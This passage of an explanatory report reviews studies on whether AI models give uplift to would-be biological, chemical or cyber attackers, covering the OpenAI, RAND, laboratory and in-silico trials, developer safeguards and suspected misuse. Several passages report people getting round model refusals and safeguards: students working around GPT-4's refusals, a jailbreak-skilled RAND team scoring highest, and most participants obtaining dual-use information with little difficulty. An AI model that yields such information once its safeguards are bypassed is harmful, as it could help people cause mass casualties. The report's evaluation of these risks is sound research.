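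Figures on actual attacks have not settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Data thefts rose between 2024 and 2025, as did ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. But Bengio and colleagues judged AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other causes. Some of the apparent rise may also reflect better detection. Anthropic argued from the Russian-speaking group's self-repairing software that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it added that capable attackers could outpace detection "at least in theory". Its evidence comes from attackers it caught using its own model. Judging the balance would also require a count of the vulnerabilities that defenders fixed before anyone could exploit them, which neither Anthropic nor Bengio and colleagues had.

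## Biological weapons, and why chemical weapons were not assessed

The interim report assessed how AI could help someone misuse biology. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, citing too little scientific work to base an assessment on. It therefore reached no conclusion about whether AI makes a chemical attack easier.

In the same pages, the Interim Report mentions an AI tool that generated plausible new toxic molecules and language models that ran automated equipment to synthesise chemicals. Both illustrate dual use, since a method that helps a drug company might also help an attacker. Neither example shows how large the risk is. Making a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule on a computer, and the report cites no measurement of how much such tools would help an attacker do it.

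### Where AI might help, and what stood in the way

A language model can explain the science, draft an experimental procedure and suggest why an experiment failed. But much of the information relevant to biological threats was already public, because legitimate researchers need it. The Interim International Scientific Report on AI Safety said it was unclear whether models gave malicious users any uplift over existing sources.

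An attacker with the right information would still have to produce a biological agent, weaponise it and deliver it, which has historically taken specialised training and hands-on experience. Some experts thought that AI, together with advances in bioengineering, might have lowered this barrier. No study had tested whether a model helped people with practical laboratory work. Experts agreed that models able to interpret images and video would be better at troubleshooting experiments in real time, but this was also untested. Robots might replace some of the manual work, though work with living systems is harder to automate than chemical reactions, and automated laboratories cost too much for most attackers. Commercial laboratories that run experiments remotely could partly offset the cost.

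AI might also help experts design worse versions of known threats or, eventually, new ones. For this risk, the report drew mostly on evidence about narrow AI, such as tools that redesign proteins. Many of these tools are freely available, which makes them hard to safeguard. However, using them took specialist knowledge, their outputs were limited, and their designs needed extensive laboratory testing. General-purpose models could operate some of these tools, but so far only to a limited extent.

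A novice would benefit most from information and practical coaching, while someone already competent would benefit most from better design tools. The experiments available in 2024 dealt almost entirely with information.

### The OpenAI and RAND studies

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists from the firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

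On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. On two of the tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. It did not make people faster, and answers in every group showed little originality. None of the differences was statistically significant.

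The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret, because they used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version did not refuse to answer.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared teams planning biological attacks with and without language models in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the think tank RAND. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, a different one for each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable)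 to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so a plan that failed on one could not make up for it on the other.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was a sound basis for an attack. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web.

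Mouton and colleagues also tried three extra teams, all with a model. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting past models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. But its biological score came mostly from its members' careful reading of published papers, and its plan did not go through the group scoring session, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

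### Why these results do not show that AI gave no help

Suppose that 5 of 25 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 10 of 25 succeed with the internet and a model. The model has apparently doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. But if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (p = 0.22, by Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually require less than 5%, so they would report no significant difference. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, p would fall to about 0.003. The smaller study was too small to show whether the model helped.

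The groups of 25 match those in the GPT-4 trial, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. RAND's study was smaller still, with four internet-only teams. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The upper end would be an improvement of almost a quarter on the internet-only average. These data are evidence against a very large benefit from the models of 2023, but not against a moderate one.

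OpenAI's statistics also caused a dispute, which Walsh (2024) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Testing many comparisons produces some "significant" differences by luck, so OpenAI used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. With 20 comparisons, this correction lowers the threshold from p = 0.05 to p = 0.0025. Critics objected that it hid a real result, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The correction was reasonable for a study with five measures and five tasks, but it made an already insensitive study even less likely to detect a real effect. Studies can avoid this problem by naming one main outcome in advance.

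Walsh pointed out that the scoring could also have hidden differences because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who knew most of the answer could score about the same as someone who knew none of it.

The interim report acknowledged part of this in a footnote, which said that it is unclear whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk, and hard to decide how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A bigger trial solves only the first problem. Even if a trial with thousands of participants had established a gain of exactly 0.88 points, nobody could say whether that gain would turn a failed attack into a successful one. OpenAI added that ordinary significance tests are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger may be far worse.

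There were other grounds for scepticism. Mouton and colleagues cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon, and those attacks caused an average of 0.25 deaths each. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. If information is easy to find but attacks are still rare, something else is probably stopping people, perhaps a lack of laboratory skill or access. A better source of information would then make little difference unless it also helped with laboratory work.

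### The judgement and its gaps

The interim report concluded that current systems posed no clear biological threat, and that future threats were hard to assess and hard to rule out. The evidence readily supports the conclusion about future threats, but the one about current systems is true only in the sense that nobody had demonstrated a threat. Two small studies of written plans could not establish more than that, especially since models' refusals had hindered some of the participants.

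The Interim International Scientific Report on AI Safety notes that nobody had tested whether general-purpose AI gives practical help in the laboratory, or investigated whether it could strengthen defences against the misuse of science. Its section on cyber attacks covers evidence about both attack and defence, but no evidence about defence was available for biology.

### Trials in the laboratory

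Researchers began to fill the largest gap within months. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory started assessing in July 2024 how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. The early hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. They were given no protocol or training in the techniques, but could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic,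 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people succeeded, even this trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

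The other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group also had more people reach the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

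The effect may have been small because the hard part was manual skill, which text cannot teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also contributed. Before one of the tasks, participants had to choose the right components on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, about one in five. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate at the manual stage was 41%.

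Nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice, and the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that novices' lack of manual skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help a novice.

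Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much inexperience would hinder an attacker. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. RAND published the paper less than two years after its own study had found no measurable benefit from using models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote that the simplest kinds of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. In the 2025 trial, however, about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks despite having the equipment, the materials and two months to practise. A real attacker might have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, but could also take longer.

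### Planning and design on a computer

AI's advantage is much clearer in work that people do on a computer. The 2025 report, which assessed both chemical and biological attacks, found that a model sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at planning tasks, but that the practical value for novices was uncertain.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four collections with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*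 (2026) compared this result with the laboratory trial and suggested that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Coding agents are reducing the need for a specialist to operate narrow biological tools, whose difficulty the interim report had treated as reassuring. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who adapted a specialised biological model with the help of a coding agent. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could also weaken the restrictions some developers place on such tools. Designs still need to be tested in a laboratory.

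There is now also some evidence on the subjects that the interim report excluded. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, using either a search engine or an unreleased model at Amazon. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one.

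| Field | Material uplift | Share of AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

The chemical result shows that a model can give expert-level instruction without providing much uplift, since people with a search engine may produce plans nearly as good. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues found that it no longer exceeded their thresholds. Their negative result should be read with the same caution as the earlier null results. Each group had about 45 people, and the test required a significant gain in two separate comparisons, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

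### Developers' safeguards

According to the 2026 report, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the interim report's finding of no clear evidence, because an inconclusive test neither establishes a risk nor rules it out. The companies added safeguards without requiring proof of the risk first.

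Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its safety policy. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision was based partly on company trials in which the model notably improved participants' planning for how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic lists protections for such models that include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, later monitoring, access controls and security against theft of the model. These protections cover known chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

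How well safeguards work is less certain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used several companies' models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. Strict filters block vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

Some developers now assess a new model's risk by comparing it with a rival model rather than with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared its Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Comparing models makes sense for a decision about release, since an attacker can already download Kimi K3. But if every developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases in risk could go unnoticed while the advantage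 AI gives an attacker over a search engine grows.

### Suspected misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure includes five cases of biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the users were scientists, and that Anthropic could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate. It acted because the consequences of failing to stop a real weapons effort could have been severe. The cases therefore don't establish that anyone used AI to pursue a weapon.

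Anthropic said that none of the cases involved its most capable models. Its latest models restrict biological research more tightly, according to an Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster WDBO.

The cases also involve trained scientists, whereas most of the trials tested novices, who have the most to learn but usually fail in the laboratory. Trained scientists already have the practical skills and can use AI for design and analysis, where it helps most. The only controlled result for experts described here comes from OpenAI's January 2024 study, which had 25 people in each group and used a model that is now several generations old.
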